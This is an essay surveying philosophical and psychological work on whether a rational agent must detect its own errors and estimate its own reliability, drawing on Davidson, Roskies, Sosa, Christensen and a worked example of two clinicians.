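# Metacognition, error detection and confidence in rational agency

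## What do error detection and confidence have to do with rationality?

Metacognition is the monitoring and regulating of one's own cognitive processes. Examples include doubting a sum and adding it up again, or deciding that you know a chapter well enough to stop reading. Psychologists have studied this ability since the 1960s, beginning with memory. Philosophers and economists came to it through theories of what makes an agent rational. On many of those theories, a rational agent must be able to recognise its own mistakes and estimate how likely it is to be right, as well as hold true beliefs and make good choices. Whether this requirement is justified depends partly on what "rational" means, and people use the word in at least three senses.

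### Coherence, success and response to evidence

Philosophers call coherence among a person's attitudes "structural rationality". The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Structural Rationality* (2023) gives the example of a woman who believes that she is a great cook, that great cooks never overcook eggs, and that she has just overcooked the eggs. The fault is in the combination of beliefs, which cannot all be true, and a critic can point this out without having tasted her food. Similarly, if a man believes that all taxes are illegitimate but that income tax is legitimate, a left-liberal and an anarcho-capitalist will disagree about which belief he should drop, but they can both see that he should not hold the two together.

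Preferences can cohere or clash in the same way. Someone who prefers tea to coffee and coffee to water, but water to tea, has preferences that run in a circle. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Bounded Rationality* describes von Neumann and Morgenstern's 1944 proof that an agent whose preferences among gambles satisfy three axioms (ordering, continuity and independence) ranks each gamble P by its expected utility, V(P) = Σ pᵢ · u(xᵢ), where pᵢ is the probability of the outcome xᵢ and u(xᵢ) is the value the agent puts on it. The axioms don't specify what the agent should want. They also assume that the probabilities are known, but a doctor with a blurred scan doesn't know them.

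Reaching one's goals is different from having consistent beliefs. *Rationality and the illusion of choice* (Evans, 2014) calls a pigeon that learns to peck a key for food "instrumentally rational". The term fits because pecking gets the pigeon what it wants, whether or not its beliefs are consistent.

Rationality also involves responding well to evidence. A believer in astrology may have a perfectly coherent set of beliefs, but critics object that the evidence does not support them. Philosophers call this side of rationality "substantive", and they usually count only the reasons available to the person. In *Rationality and Normativity*, Brunero imagines that someone has secretly poisoned his morning coffee. He drinks it and falls ill, so his choice fails badly by the test of success, but it was not irrational because he had no evidence of the poison. An irrational choice can also succeed,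 as when a man stakes his life savings on a horse and wins.

One more case from the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy comes closest to metacognition. A baseball fan believes that the Orioles will win today, on evidence too thin to support the belief. She overrates her evidence rather than defying it, so her attitudes do not clash, at least in the narrow sense of coherence that the entry favours. A search for contradictions would therefore miss her mistake, which lies in her estimate of how good her evidence is.

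### Judging an answer and judging how someone reached it

We can judge an agent by the answer it reaches or by how it reached it. Simon made this distinction for economists in *From substantive to procedural rationality*. Given the prices and contents of foods and a list of nutritional requirements, there is one lowest cost for an adequate diet, and a shopper who doesn't reach it has failed, however she reasoned. Simon called this standard "substantive" rationality, meaning that behaviour fits the agent's goals. The name is unfortunate, because philosophers who now use the term mean responding to reasons. Behaviour is procedurally rational, in Simon's terms, when it results from appropriate deliberation.

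The difference between judging an answer and judging the process behind it matters most where nobody can compute the best answer. A salesman with many cities to visit has a shortest route, but the number of possible routes grows so fast that no computer can check them all. It makes little sense to blame him for missing the shortest route, but we can still ask whether he used a good method for finding a decent one. Sometimes only the process is at fault. In wishful thinking, the wish may be harmless and the belief may even be true, but the person should not have formed the belief because of the wish.

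Simon's interest in process came from his work on what he later named bounded rationality, the rationality of agents with limited information and limited power to compute. Economic theory had assumed a chooser who knows the options, ranks every outcome and calculates the best. In *A Behavioral Model of Rational Choice* (1955), Simon instead proposed a chooser who sets a satisfactory level and takes the first option that reaches it. A man selling his house might set $15,000 as acceptable and take the first offer of at least that much, without waiting to learn what other buyers would pay. In chess, Simon estimated that sixteen moves from the middle of a game allow about 10²⁴ legal continuations. By looking only for clearly won positions, he cut the lines he had to examine to fewer than 100. Such a chooser has to judge when an answer is good enough to stop, which is a judgement about its own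 thinking.

Bounded rationality also makes it harder to infer from a person's mistake that she was irrational. Evans points out that psychologists do not call people irrational for failing a long anagram or falling for a visual illusion, but attribute the error to a limited system. He thinks errors in reasoning deserve the same treatment. Neglecting base rates (how common a condition is to begin with) is a mistake, but it shows no special defect of rationality in someone who never studied statistics. That seems right about single errors, but it doesn't settle how to judge an agent that has no idea when it is likely to err.

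### The loop of monitoring and control

The standard picture of metacognition comes from two memory psychologists, Nelson and Narens. Their *Metamemory* (1990) divides cognitive processes into two levels. At the object-level, a person does ordinary mental work, such as memorising a word or searching for a name. The meta-level contains a model of that work. Information flows between the levels in both directions, which Nelson and Narens compared to using a telephone handset. In monitoring, which is like listening, the meta-level receives information about how the work is going. In control, which is like speaking, the meta-level sends a signal that starts, continues, changes or ends the work.

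Monitoring and control are both necessary, because a person has to know what effects their attempts at control are having and be able to adjust in response.

A student preparing for an examination sets a level of mastery that she thinks the test will demand, studies an item, and judges how well she now knows it. If her judgement falls short of the target, she studies the item for longer, perhaps with a different technique, and judges again until she reaches the target. This loop can fail, even when she follows it correctly, if her judgements are inaccurate. In an experiment that Nelson and Narens describe, people were told to study each item until they were sure of recalling everything, but on the test they recalled 49 per cent. They had stopped studying too soon because they greatly overestimated how well they knew the items.

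Nelson and Narens treated introspection as an instrument, like a telescope, whose accuracy and distortions are both worth measuring. They reasoned that people act on their impressions of how they are doing, accurate or not, so explaining what people do requires knowing those impressions. Researchers disagree about how much thought the loop between monitoring and control requires. Some hold that feelings of ease or doubt can drive it without any thoughts about mental states.

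Error detection and confidence are two products of monitoring. An agent detects an error when it recognises, without being told, that its own judgement or act was wrong. Its confidence is its estimate of the probability that its judgement or choice is correct. Yeung and Summerfield (2012), in *Metacognition in human decision-making*, observe that researchers have mostly studied the two separately, with different tasks. In studies of error detection, people make easy choices in a hurry and usually know at once when they have pressed the wrong key. In studies of confidence, people do hard tasks, such as telling which way a cloud of flickering dots is drifting. They feel more or less sure of their answers, but seldom feel certain that they were wrong. Yeung and Summerfield still regard the two judgements as closely related. They see uses for both, since an agent can avoid repeating a mistake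 it has noticed and can avoid risking too much on evidence it knows is poor.

### Two clinicians with the same accuracy

A hypothetical case shows what this adds to accuracy. Ana and Ben each read 100 scans for signs of a disease, and each would get 80 right and 20 wrong. After each scan, they can either give a diagnosis or order a further test, which for simplicity always gives the correct answer. Each feels unsure about 30 of the scans.

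| | Right, of the 70 scans that felt sure | Right, of the 30 scans that felt doubtful |
|---|---|---|
| Ana | 65 (93%) | 15 (50%) |
| Ben | 56 (80%) | 24 (80%) |

Psychologists use the term "metacognitive sensitivity" for how well a person's confidence separates their correct judgements from their mistaken ones. Ana has high metacognitive sensitivity because she mostly doubts the judgements she gets wrong, while Ben has none because his doubts are unrelated to his mistakes.

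If a test has a cost of 1 and a wrong diagnosis a cost of 10, each clinician's mistakes cost 200 without further tests. If both order a test whenever they feel unsure, Ana's total cost is 80, with 30 for tests and 50 for the five errors she still misses. Ben's is 170, with the same 30 for tests and 140 for fourteen missed errors. He would do better to ignore how sure he feels and test everybody, at a cost of 100.

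If p is the chance that a diagnosis is right, the expected loss from going ahead without a test is 10 × (1 − p). The test is worth ordering when this exceeds 1, which happens when p is below 90 per cent. Ana's p is above that threshold when she feels sure and below it when she feels doubtful, so she can order the test only for the doubtful cases. Ben's p is 80 per cent however he feels. If he said "80 per cent" after every scan, he would be perfectly calibrated, meaning that his stated confidence would match how often he is right, but he still couldn't pick out the patients who need the test.

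It is unclear whether Ben is less rational than Ana or only less well equipped. He reads scans as accurately as she does, and nothing in the story makes his beliefs inconsistent, but he does worse at reaching the goal they share. On Evans's view of reasoning errors, this is a limitation, and nobody should blame him for it. But if the hospital gave him a record of his past readings showing that his doubts predict nothing, and he kept ordering tests by feel, he would be disregarding evidence about himself. The charge of irrationality would then look much stronger.

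### Standards that apply and standards that bind

Anyone can check whether a clinician meets the standard "Order a test whenever your confidence is below 90 per cent", but whether she ought to meet it is a further question. Brunero notes that fashion requires people not to wear socks with sandals. A man who wears both has broken the rule, but he may still wonder why he should care. McPherson and Plunkett (2024), in *The Fragmentation of Authoritative Normativity*, describe a similar contrast between the rules of board games or social clubs and whatever settles what people "really and truly" should do.

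A standard binds an agent when the agent has a reason to comply with it beyond the fact that it applies to the case. In Brunero's terms, a standard is weakly normative if there is always some reason to comply, which other reasons may outweigh, and strongly normative if the reason to comply always outweighs the others.

A standard isn't binding just because it works best. Brunero borrows two characters from Kant, a physician who intends to heal a patient and a murderer who intends to poison a victim. Both get distracted and never form the intention to prepare the dose they know they need. A habit of checking their own progress would help them equally, but few people would conclude that the murderer ought to acquire it. "Works best" always means best for some purpose and under some weighting of the drawbacks, and the weighting can be challenged too. If a wrong diagnosis counted only twice as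 much as a test, the threshold for Ana and Ben would drop from 90 per cent to 50. The arithmetic doesn't determine which weighting a clinician should use.

The gap between applying and binding is widest for coherence. Brunero imagines believing that he ought to exercise but not intending to, when a wise doctor has in fact forbidden it. He could become coherent by resolving to exercise, but he would probably be worse off. Coherence also doesn't seem valuable for its own sake. Philosophers have tried to ground it in something else that matters, such as governing oneself or being intelligible to others, but according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, no such proposal has yet been shown to escape the main objections. Responding to evidence is easier to defend because the evidence itself supplies the reasons. A person who asks why he should accept an election result can look at the vote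 counts. Self-monitoring is a mixed case. Ben's record is evidence, so he has reason to heed it, but it is less clear what reason he had to keep a record in the first place.

Some philosophers doubt that bindingness is a special property. Howard and Laskowski (2025), in *Robust vs Formal Normativity II*, argue that what a person ought to do is what all the reasons together favour. On their view, reasons of etiquette sit on the same scale as moral reasons but weigh much less, just as a cent is worth much less than a dollar. This would remove the need for a mysterious extra authority, but philosophers would still have to say which reasons favour self-monitoring and how much they weigh against the time and effort it takes.

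Two questions about Ben therefore need separate answers. The first is why rationality should require him to monitor himself at all, when he is already as accurate as his colleague. The second is why the standards for good self-monitoring should have authority over him.

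## Must an agent be able to recognise its own mistakes?

Anyone who says that rationality requires more of Ben than accuracy needs an argument. The American philosopher Donald Davidson argued that a creature with no grasp of what it is to be mistaken has no beliefs at all, so it is not a candidate for being rational. Many later philosophers have thought that this requirement is too strong, but they disagree about what should replace it.

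### Davidson's argument from surprise

Davidson (2004), in *Problems of Rationality*, described someone who believes that there is a dragon in the closet, opens the door and sees no dragon. He is surprised, because this is not what he expected. Davidson thought that nobody could have beliefs without being open to surprises of this kind. He spread the argument over several essays, but it comes down to five steps:

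1. A creature that has beliefs must be capable of surprise, because to believe something is to expect the world to be a certain way.
2. To be surprised, the creature must see that what it believed was false.
3. To see this, it must have a concept of objective truth. It must understand, however dimly, that what is true does not depend on what it thinks or wants.
4. A creature can have this concept only if it communicates with others in language.
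5. So only creatures with language have beliefs.

Surprise, in Davidson's sense, involves noticing a difference between what one thought and what is the case. An animal can jump at a loud bang without being surprised in this way. He denied that surprises could teach a creature the concept of truth, because it would already need the concept to be surprised.

Davidson imagined designing a robot that moves about, gathers its own energy, defends itself and learns to tell things apart. The robot could make mistakes, but only from the point of view of its designers, who gave it a purpose. It would have no idea of a difference between how things seem and how they are. Davidson took the same view of an earthworm that eats poison. In his view, the poison was just a stimulus that caused the worm to eat. The worm did not mistake the poison for food, because it never classified the poison as anything.

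Oderberg, Hill and colleagues (2024) use the word "mistake" more broadly in *Biological Mistake Theory and the Question of Function*, treating mistakes as something that organisms and other living systems make in general. Davidson's point still holds, since a worm that makes a mistake in this sense may be unable to recognise it.

The step to language is the least obvious. Davidson claimed in *Indeterminism and Antirealism* that without communication we would have no basis for the idea of being wrong. He thought we get that idea from a triangle, in which two creatures respond to the same thing in the world and to each other's responses. Murphy, in the teaching notes *Donald Davidson*, illustrates this with two monkeys that scream when they see a lion. One day, in poor light, one monkey reacts to a lion as if it were a gazelle. The other monkey can see both the lion and the wrong reaction,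 so it has an example of a mistake in front of it. A lone monkey that misread the lion would suffer for it, but that would not make it able to think that it had been wrong.

This bears on rationality because Davidson held that being a rational animal consists in having attitudes such as belief, desire and intention, however confused or unjustified. Anyone who can talk meets that standard easily. If a biopsy contradicted one of Ben's readings, he would know at once that he had been wrong, so he passes Davidson's test. Even if the argument succeeds, it shows only that an agent must understand what a mistake is, and a person can understand that while being very bad at spotting his own.

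### Surprise without language

The philosopher Adina Roskies (2015) thinks the argument fails. In *Davidson on Believers*, she reconstructs it from two claims, that whatever has beliefs has a concept of belief and that whatever has that concept has language. She replies that the argument depends on how much it takes to have the concept, and that no single answer makes both claims true.

Davidson argues that having beliefs requires the concept of belief, which in turn requires language. Suppose this concept includes an understanding that other people can hold false beliefs. On the standard tests, children show this understanding only at about the age of four. But a two-year-old who says "I think the ball is under the bed" plainly has beliefs, so having beliefs can't require a concept this rich, and Davidson's argument fails. Some psychologists argue that infants show the same understanding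 on simpler tests before they can talk. If those psychologists are right, the argument still fails, because the concept doesn't require language.

On another reading of Davidson, a creature needs only to grasp that the world can differ from how it takes the world to be. Roskies thinks he intended this reading, which fits what he wrote about surprise. She replies by citing an experiment by the psychologist Karen Wynn, who let five-month-old infants watch her put a toy behind a screen and then add another. When she lowered the screen, the infants looked longer if they saw one toy than if they saw the expected two. Monkeys, which never learn to speak, also look longer at unexpected outcomes. Roskies concludes that surprise does not depend on language.

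That conclusion holds only if looking longer is surprise in Davidson's sense. On Roskies's account, the infant could keep an image of two toys in mind, compare it with the scene, and trust the scene over the image. An engineer could build the same comparison into Davidson's robot, which he said had no idea of error. His defenders can therefore say that the infant registers a mismatch without recognising that it had believed something false. But they then need some other sign of genuine surprise, and if they accept only speech, they have assumed the link with language that they set out to prove. Roskies also mentions unpublished work by the psychologist Susan Carey that questions the interpretation of some of this evidence.

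A reading between these two requires a believer to be able to attribute states of mind to itself and others. There is less evidence about whether creatures without language can do this, but Roskies finds no argument in Davidson for requiring it of believers. The requirement also seems backwards, since a creature must presumably be able to have beliefs before it can have beliefs about them. Pompe-Alama, in *Roskies' reconstruction of Davidson*, a commentary on the paper, grants that someone may need a concept of belief to recognise a belief as her own or to justify what she does, but doubts that anyone needs one just to believe something.

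Roskies thinks the argument persuades because readers change what they mean by "concept of belief" halfway through. They have the thin concept in mind when they agree that every believer must have it, and the rich one when they agree that having it requires language.

The triangle argument also has problems. Roskies points out that two creatures could form a triangle by acting together without speech, and the most speech-like thing Murphy's monkeys do is scream. She adds that a creature must already take its companion to be part of the outside world before it can learn from the companion's reactions that an outside world exists.

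An agent might get the idea of an independent world in some other way. Hurley, in *Making sense of animals*, traces it to the resistance we meet when we try to do things. When a person turns her head to the right, she expects a stationary object to shift left in her visual field, and if it stays in the same place in her visual field, she sees it as moving. When someone with paralysed eye muscles tries to move her eyes, the world seems to her to move. Perceivers constantly track which changes depend on their own movements, and a solitary animal could do this too.

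None of this proves that animals have beliefs. Roskies claims only to have removed a reason for denying it.

### Trying again and revising a strategy

Susan Hurley, a philosopher of mind, kept two of Davidson's ideas and dropped the rest. One is holism, the idea that attitudes make sense only in combination. As Davidson put it, nobody can wonder whether she is seeing a black snake unless she also believes things like that snakes are animals and that they have no feet. The other is that an agent with reasons must be capable of mistakes. Hurley applied both to action and argued that an animal can meet these conditions without language, general concepts or any ability to interpret other minds.

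The conditions exclude an animal that has only learned to salivate where food usually arrives. It keeps salivating even if this causes the experimenter to withhold the food, because it was never salivating in order to get food. An agent that acts for reasons is more flexible. It combines what it wants with what it perceives, so it can use the same means for different ends and try another means when one fails. Its actions can also be inconsistent with one another or badly suited to its goal, in which case it has gone wrong by the standard of its own ends.

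Hurley thought an animal's reasons for acting might be tied to particular settings. An animal might choose sensibly among ways of dealing with a rival but be unable to apply the same pattern of reasoning to anything else. She called these limited abilities "islands of practical rationality". A person with full conceptual abilities can separate the parts of an inference and reuse them in any context.

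Hurley rejected the objection that a reason for acting is just a belief about what one should do, and therefore requires concepts. Hurley argued that this view would make conflicts between reasons very hard to understand. A man can have a good reason to stay at a party and a good reason to leave. If his reasons were the beliefs "I should stay" and "I should leave", at least one of them would have to be false.

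Hurley's argument makes it plausible that an agent must be able to fail by its own standards and change course, but it doesn't show that the agent must ever think "I was wrong".

The French philosopher Joëlle Proust reaches a similar requirement from biology in *Rationality and metacognition in non-human animals* (2006). She distrusts attempts to understand animals by asking what reasons a human would give for doing the same thing. She starts instead from viability theory, a branch of mathematics that deals with control systems. An organism is viable as long as it stays within the limits that allow it to survive and reproduce, and two kinds of regularity determine how it can do this. Regulation laws determine what each action achieves in given circumstances. For instance, a starving animal may be able to eat food that is easy to find and so regain the energy to search for food that takes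 more effort. Feedback laws determine which of these actions a particular animal can use, given what it has learned from its past attempts.

Proust defines rationality as a disposition of systems that aim to stay viable by relying on their cognitive capacities. Bacteria also stay viable, but without cognition, so she does not count them as rational. The definition has to allow for failure, since even a well-designed agent can die by accident, and a strategy that fails because the world changed unpredictably was not irrational. A strategy that ignores relevant and well-known constraints is irrational in what Proust calls the narrow sense, but the agent that adopted it may still be rational in a wider sense if it can revise its strategies in light of its errors.

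Proust's definition is sensible when applied to Ben. Ordering tests by feel is a poor strategy for him, but he remains rational in the wider sense if he would drop it once the results came in. But results don't always come in. A missed diagnosis may take years to surface, and an agent that learns only from observed failures has to fail before it can learn. The definition therefore supports a need to correct known errors more strongly than a need to suspect errors in advance.

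### Repairing an error and grasping a norm

Kristin Andrews, a philosopher who works on animal minds, notes in *Metacognition, Agency, and Errors* that philosophers usually require an autonomous agent to think about its own reasons, which takes beliefs about beliefs. She worries that adult humans would rarely meet this standard. She and her colleague Santiago Amaya instead define an agent as an organism that can grasp norms and modify its behaviour to fit them. To find such organisms, they look for animals that correct their own mistakes without anyone pointing them out. They reason that an animal could not do this unless it grasped some norm and was motivated to comply with it.

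Andrews collected examples from researchers. An orangutan named Siti was eating rattan, a climbing palm, and was about to bite four leaves from the tip instead of three, the correct place. With her mouth open, she paused, looked at the tip, moved up one leaf and bit there. The zoologist Konrad Lorenz had a goose that came indoors every evening, walked to a mirror and then went upstairs to bed. One night he let it in late and it ran straight upstairs. It then stopped, came back down to the mirror, and went up again.

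These stories show correction more clearly than they show a grasp of norms. The goose may have had a fixed routine that felt incomplete without the mirror, and Andrews herself asks whether it was a tic. Correction alone is not enough to show a grasp of norms, since a thermostat corrects a room's temperature and nobody thinks it grasps a norm. Whether correction can create a norm is a separate question. A reader of Andrews's post objected that such anecdotes pick out whatever looks human in an animal's behaviour. Andrews replied that experiments with rhesus monkeys support the same conclusion, but she accepted that the mechanism behind the monkeys' performance was still disputed.

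Another philosopher, Kristina Musholt, asked why we should give up the idea that agency, at least in its fullest human form, involves responding to reasons. If you ask someone why she crossed the street, she can usually tell you, and if she can't, you may suspect she wasn't fully in control of what she did. Andrews answered that children are not very good at giving reasons until middle childhood, and that something must already distinguish them from rocks. She was willing to treat her kind of agency as a basic one that typically develops before the autonomous kind.

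### Being able to answer for one's beliefs

Musholt's question comes close to a demand that Robert Brandom, John McDowell and Richard Moran make of rational believers. Melis and Blakey (2025), in *Epistemic Rationality Begins Unreflectively*, call this position reflectivism. Reflectivists accept that people form most of their beliefs without thinking about evidence, but hold that such a belief is rational only if the believer could afterwards ask whether she has good reasons for it. Answering would require her to identify her evidence and assess how well it supports the belief. McDowell, quoted by Melis and Blakey, writes of an "obligation to reflect on the credentials" of the links we draw between experience and belief.

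Reflectivists make this demand because a creature might respond to evidence very reliably and still have no idea why its beliefs are the right ones to hold. They think such a creature lacks the self-understanding that makes a subject rational. "Rational" here means responsive to evidence, so Proust's viable animals are not relevant. On the reflectivist view, the beliefs of animals and very young children are rational only in a loose or metaphorical sense.

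Critics reply that the demand threatens a regress. If a belief is justified only when the believer can assess her evidence for it, that assessment is a further judgement that seems to need assessing in turn. Melis and Blakey cite such arguments by Paul Boghossian, Hilary Kornblith and Crispin Wright, but their own reply is about how reflection could develop from something simpler.

New information can count against a belief in two ways. One kind, called an overriding defeater, is evidence that the belief is false. If you think there are tomatoes in the pantry but look and find none, the empty shelf is an overriding defeater. You come to believe there are no tomatoes without thinking about evidence at all. A child who believes her toy is in the red box, and finds the box empty, changes her mind in the same way before she can explain why.

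The other case involves an undermining defeater, which removes the support for a belief without showing that the belief is false. A stranger in an unfamiliar city tells you the way to the post office, and a traffic warden then warns you that the stranger is a compulsive liar. You suspend judgement rather than conclude that the post office is somewhere else. To do so, you must identify what the stranger said as your evidence and judge that it is likely to mislead you. Reflectivists regard these two abilities as the mark of a rational subject.

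Melis and Blakey argue that a child could acquire these abilities by repeating what she already does. Their example is a new colleague, Sam, who says he will be at the meeting, join you for lunch and send you a document, and does none of these things. Each time, you replace a belief with its negation, as you did with the tomatoes. You then generalise from these corrections that Sam is unreliable, and you withhold belief the next time he promises something. Melis and Blakey describe this as applying one procedure to its own results: each piece of evidence produces a belief about the world, and many of those beliefs together then serve as evidence for a single belief about the source. Experiments in which three- and four-year-olds learn to distrust an adult who misnames familiar objects fit this account, although Melis and Blakey concede that simple association might explain them.

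A critic may object that "Sam is unreliable" really means "Sam is an unreliable source of evidence for believing things", which already contains a thought about belief. Melis and Blakey accept that fully grasping the thought requires thinking about belief, but they reply that people acquire concepts gradually. A child can pick out glasses, and ask for the red one, long before she can say what distinguishes a glass from a cup. Similarly, she might group several statements together and distrust them before she can say what evidence is evidence for.

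Reflectivists can also reply that a child at this stage is only becoming rational. Melis and Blakey answer that anyone who says this must name a mechanism that reflective minds have and unreflective minds lack, while their own account needs no such mechanism. This is a good answer to the claim that reflective and unreflective minds differ in kind. It is less effective against someone who reserves the word "rational" for subjects who can defend their beliefs, because showing how an ability develops does not settle the stage at which we should call it rational.

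### What recognition adds to correction

There is a strong case that agents must be able to correct their errors. An agent that never changed course after failing would rarely achieve its goals, and someone who kept expecting to find tomatoes on a shelf they could see was empty would be ignoring evidence. But neither correction requires the agent to think about having made an error.

The main argument for requiring an agent to recognise its own mistakes is that it can correct a false belief without questioning the source of that belief. Suppose someone remembers having tomatoes and eggs, but finds no tomatoes in the pantry. She can correct her belief about the tomatoes and still trust her memory about the eggs. If she recognises that her memory was wrong, she has a reason to check the eggs too.

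Ben is in a similar position. Suppose the hospital sends him the right diagnosis after each of his 20 errors, and he accepts every one. He has corrected all his mistakes, but he will keep making new ones at the same rate. To use tests better, he has to be sensitive to a pattern across his errors, which are as common when he feels sure as when he feels doubtful. He could notice this by thinking about his errors as errors. But a learning process that gradually weakened the influence of his doubts would change his choices in the same way, so better performance alone doesn't show that he needs to think about his errors this way. He does need to recognise the pattern himself to explain to a colleague why he has stopped ordering tests by feel.

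## Must a thinker estimate how reliable its own judgement is?

Someone can correct every mistake others point out and still have no idea how often she is right. Ernest Sosa, a philosopher at Rutgers University, thinks the best kind of knowledge requires some idea of how often one is right. He argues for this by comparing a judgement to an archer's shot.

### Choosing when to shoot

In *The Virtue Epistemologists. Interview with Ernest Sosa* (Marshall, 2016), Sosa contrasts a tournament archer, who has to shoot when her turn comes, with Diana, a hunter who can let an animal go and wait for a better chance. Whether Diana should shoot depends on the distance, the light, the wind and how many arrows she has left. If she is down to her last arrow in a wood full of game, a very long shot is a bad choice even if she happens to hit.

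Sosa calls an attempt "apt" if it succeeds because of the agent's competence. An attempt can be skilful and successful without being apt. Greco, in a review of Sosa's *Epistemic Explanations*, gives the example of an archer who aims well but hits the target only because one gust of wind blows the arrow off course and another blows it back.

Now suppose that Diana, rather drunk, shoots at a distant animal in the dark and hits it through superb skill. Her shot is apt, but she should not have taken it. A shot is "fully apt" when the shooter hits the target through skill and took the shot because she had competently judged that she was likely enough to succeed through skill. *Knowledge, Reflection, and Action* (Sosa, 2015) lists three things that go into this judgement: her skill, the shape she is in (awake, alert and sober or not) and her situation, such as the light and the distance.

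Sosa thinks judgement has the same structure. A quiz contestant who guesses wants only to be right, whereas a cancer specialist who gives a diagnosis wants to be right through her expertise. She therefore needs some sense of whether her expertise is good enough for the case. Sosa calls knowledge without this self-assessment "animal" and knowledge with it "reflective".

According to Sosa, a thinker should answer a question if and only if the answer would be apt. She can therefore go wrong by answering when she isn't reliable enough, or by holding back when she is. Suspending judgement is like an archer holding fire, and an archer who only shot at targets a foot away would never miss, but Sosa says that this would be an unimpressive competence.

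Ben and Ana, the clinicians who each read 80 of 100 scans correctly, show why both failures matter. Suppose their hospital accepts a diagnosis only if the reader has at least a 90 per cent chance of being right. Ana can diagnose the 70 scans she feels sure about, because she is right about 93 per cent of them, and suspend judgement on the rest. Ben has an 80 per cent chance of being right on every scan, however sure he feels, so he would have to suspend judgement on all 100.

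A fully apt attempt can still be a terrible thing to do. Sosa gives the example of an assassin whose shot is superbly chosen and aimed. His theory is about what makes a judgement good as a judgement, and he leaves open what further value judging well has.

Sosa also doesn't demand reflective knowledge everywhere. In everyday life, people trust their memories and other people without checking, and Sosa thinks this is usually fine. He expects more in a courtroom, a laboratory or a doctor's office, where people have to weigh all the reasons they have. Suppose you clearly remember an event from your childhood, and your memory of it is in fact excellent. You then learn that memories of this kind are much less reliable than people used to think. Sosa holds that once the question comes up for serious scrutiny, you have to go by the reasons you now have, including this new evidence, even though your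 memory is accurate.

### Guesses and negligible risks

Guessing is a problem for Sosa's account of animal knowledge. He imagines a patient reading an eye chart. Near the bottom the letters blur and she feels that she is only guessing, but year after year she gets them right without knowing that she does. Sosa counts her answers as apt, and as a low grade of animal knowledge. She lacks only a competent view of her own reliability.

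One objection is that a person who thinks she is guessing doesn't know the answer, however often she is right. Workers who sort newly hatched chicks by sex are very accurate but can't say how they do it. A worker who believes her verdicts may well know which chicks are male. But if she sincerely says she is guessing, she accepts a greater risk of error than knowledge allows, and her low opinion of her method counts against her verdict.

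Sosa can correctly reply that the eye patient's answers are no accident, since they come from good eyesight. But this doesn't explain why her own doubts should be irrelevant. If the objection succeeds, a low estimate of one's own reliability can destroy even animal knowledge, though such knowledge doesn't require having an estimate.

A different objection is that nobody can assess every risk. A baseball player might make a brilliant catch at night without considering that the floodlights could easily have failed at that moment. If a fully apt catch required her to assess the lighting, hardly anybody would make one. If she then had to check her assessment, the checking might never end.

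Sosa answers that athletes and thinkers can make "default assumptions". Unless something suggests otherwise, they may take it for granted that the lights will stay on, without needing to know it. Greco agrees that an athlete doesn't need to know that the lights are secure, but he doubts that she has to assume anything about them. It may be enough that the lights do stay on, and he thinks Sosa's earlier theory already allowed for this. He also doubts that ordinary human knowledge usually involves aiming at aptness as well as truth, and asks when and how people would acquire such a complicated aim.

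Greco's doubts seem reasonable, and they weaken the requirement. Perhaps a thinker can ignore her own reliability until she gets some sign that it is poor.

### The sleepless doctor and the pilot

Philosophers call evidence about how reliable one's own thinking or evidence is "higher-order evidence". The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Epistemic Self-Doubt* gives an example from the philosopher David Christensen. A doctor has just diagnosed an embolism, a blockage in a blood vessel, when someone points out that she hasn't slept for 36 hours. Nothing about the patient has changed, but it seems that the doctor should become less confident and go over the case again or ask a colleague.

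You can ignore some remarks of this kind, such as a known practical joker telling you with a smirk that you have swallowed a hallucinogenic drug.

In *Rationality for the Self-Aware*, Christensen concentrates on the case of Amelia, a pilot flying an unpressurised plane. She wonders whether she has enough fuel to reach Sitka, which is further than she had planned to go. She reads her instruments, applies a formula and concludes that she does. She then notices that she is at 11,000 feet, where the risk of hypoxia, or lack of oxygen, is high. Hypoxia damages people's judgement without making them feel impaired, and they often feel particularly good. In fact, Amelia is not affected and her calculation is correct.

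Christensen argues that she should nevertheless lose confidence that she has enough fuel. He says she might defend staying confident by reasoning that the formula shows she has enough fuel, that this is what she calculated, and that hypoxia therefore hasn't impaired her on this occasion. The argument is obviously bad, because it relies on the calculation she has reason to distrust. A pilot with severe hypoxia could give the same argument for a wrong answer.

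To rule this out, Christensen proposes a requirement he calls Independence. When Amelia judges how reliable her thinking is, she must not rely on the reasoning that the evidence of hypoxia calls into question. If she sets the calculation aside, she knows only that she is a pilot at 11,000 feet who has just done some mental arithmetic. People in that position often get their sums wrong, so she should not be confident in the result.

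This differs from the undermining defeaters that give everyone the same reason for doubt. If a red light is shining on a cloth, anyone who learns about the light has less reason to think that the cloth is red. But Amelia's altitude gives no reason for doubt to someone on the ground who has worked through the same instrument readings. That person can be confident that Amelia will reach Sitka, but Amelia can't, even though both have the same readings and formula.

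Christensen admits that his view has a price. Suppose that Amelia passes the time with a logic puzzle instead. A reliable friend has given her a note with two facts on it:

- Karla was born in May if and only if Kayla was not.
- Either Kayla was born in May, or both Layla and Lola were.

Amelia correctly works out that if Karla was born in May, so was Layla. Then she sees the altimeter. If she loses confidence in her conclusion, she will be less confident in it than in the two facts together, even though they guarantee it. That breaks the rule of probability that a statement can't be less probable than something that entails it. If she stays confident, she ignores the evidence about her own thinking. Christensen concludes that every option violates some requirement of ideal rationality. He thinks losing confidence is clearly the better option but still imperfect, and that Amelia is not to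 blame for the imperfection.

### Believing what the evidence supports

Other philosophers hold that Amelia should believe what her instrument readings actually support, which is that she has enough fuel. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Brian Weatherson and Allen Coates argue that a rule of rationality still applies to someone who has evidence that she broke it. Ralph Wedgwood argues that a belief can be justified when the evidence supports it, whether or not the believer has correct views about that support. Maria Lasonen-Aarnio doubts that any general rule makes self-doubt always count against a belief. Such a rule would have to specify how to be rational given evidence that one has not been rational, which she thinks leads to contradictory advice and paradox.

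These arguments have some force. Amelia did nothing wrong in her calculation, and it seems harsh that a misleading altitude reading should require her to give up a belief she was entitled to. But defenders of this view need to say what she should think about the calculation itself. If she stays sure that it was sound, she will never revise her beliefs when she gets evidence of her own errors, which is dangerous in a pilot. If she accepts that it may well have been unsound, she will think something like "I have enough fuel, but my evidence doesn't show that I do."

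Philosophers call this state "epistemic akrasia", after the Greek word for acting against one's better judgement. Richard Feldman objects that if what Amelia thinks is true, she has no good grounds for thinking it. Sophie Horowitz asks how Amelia could explain reaching a true belief that her evidence didn't support. She would have to attribute it to luck. Worse, if she reasoned this way on many flights, she could count each confident conclusion as a success and infer from that record that altitude never affects her.

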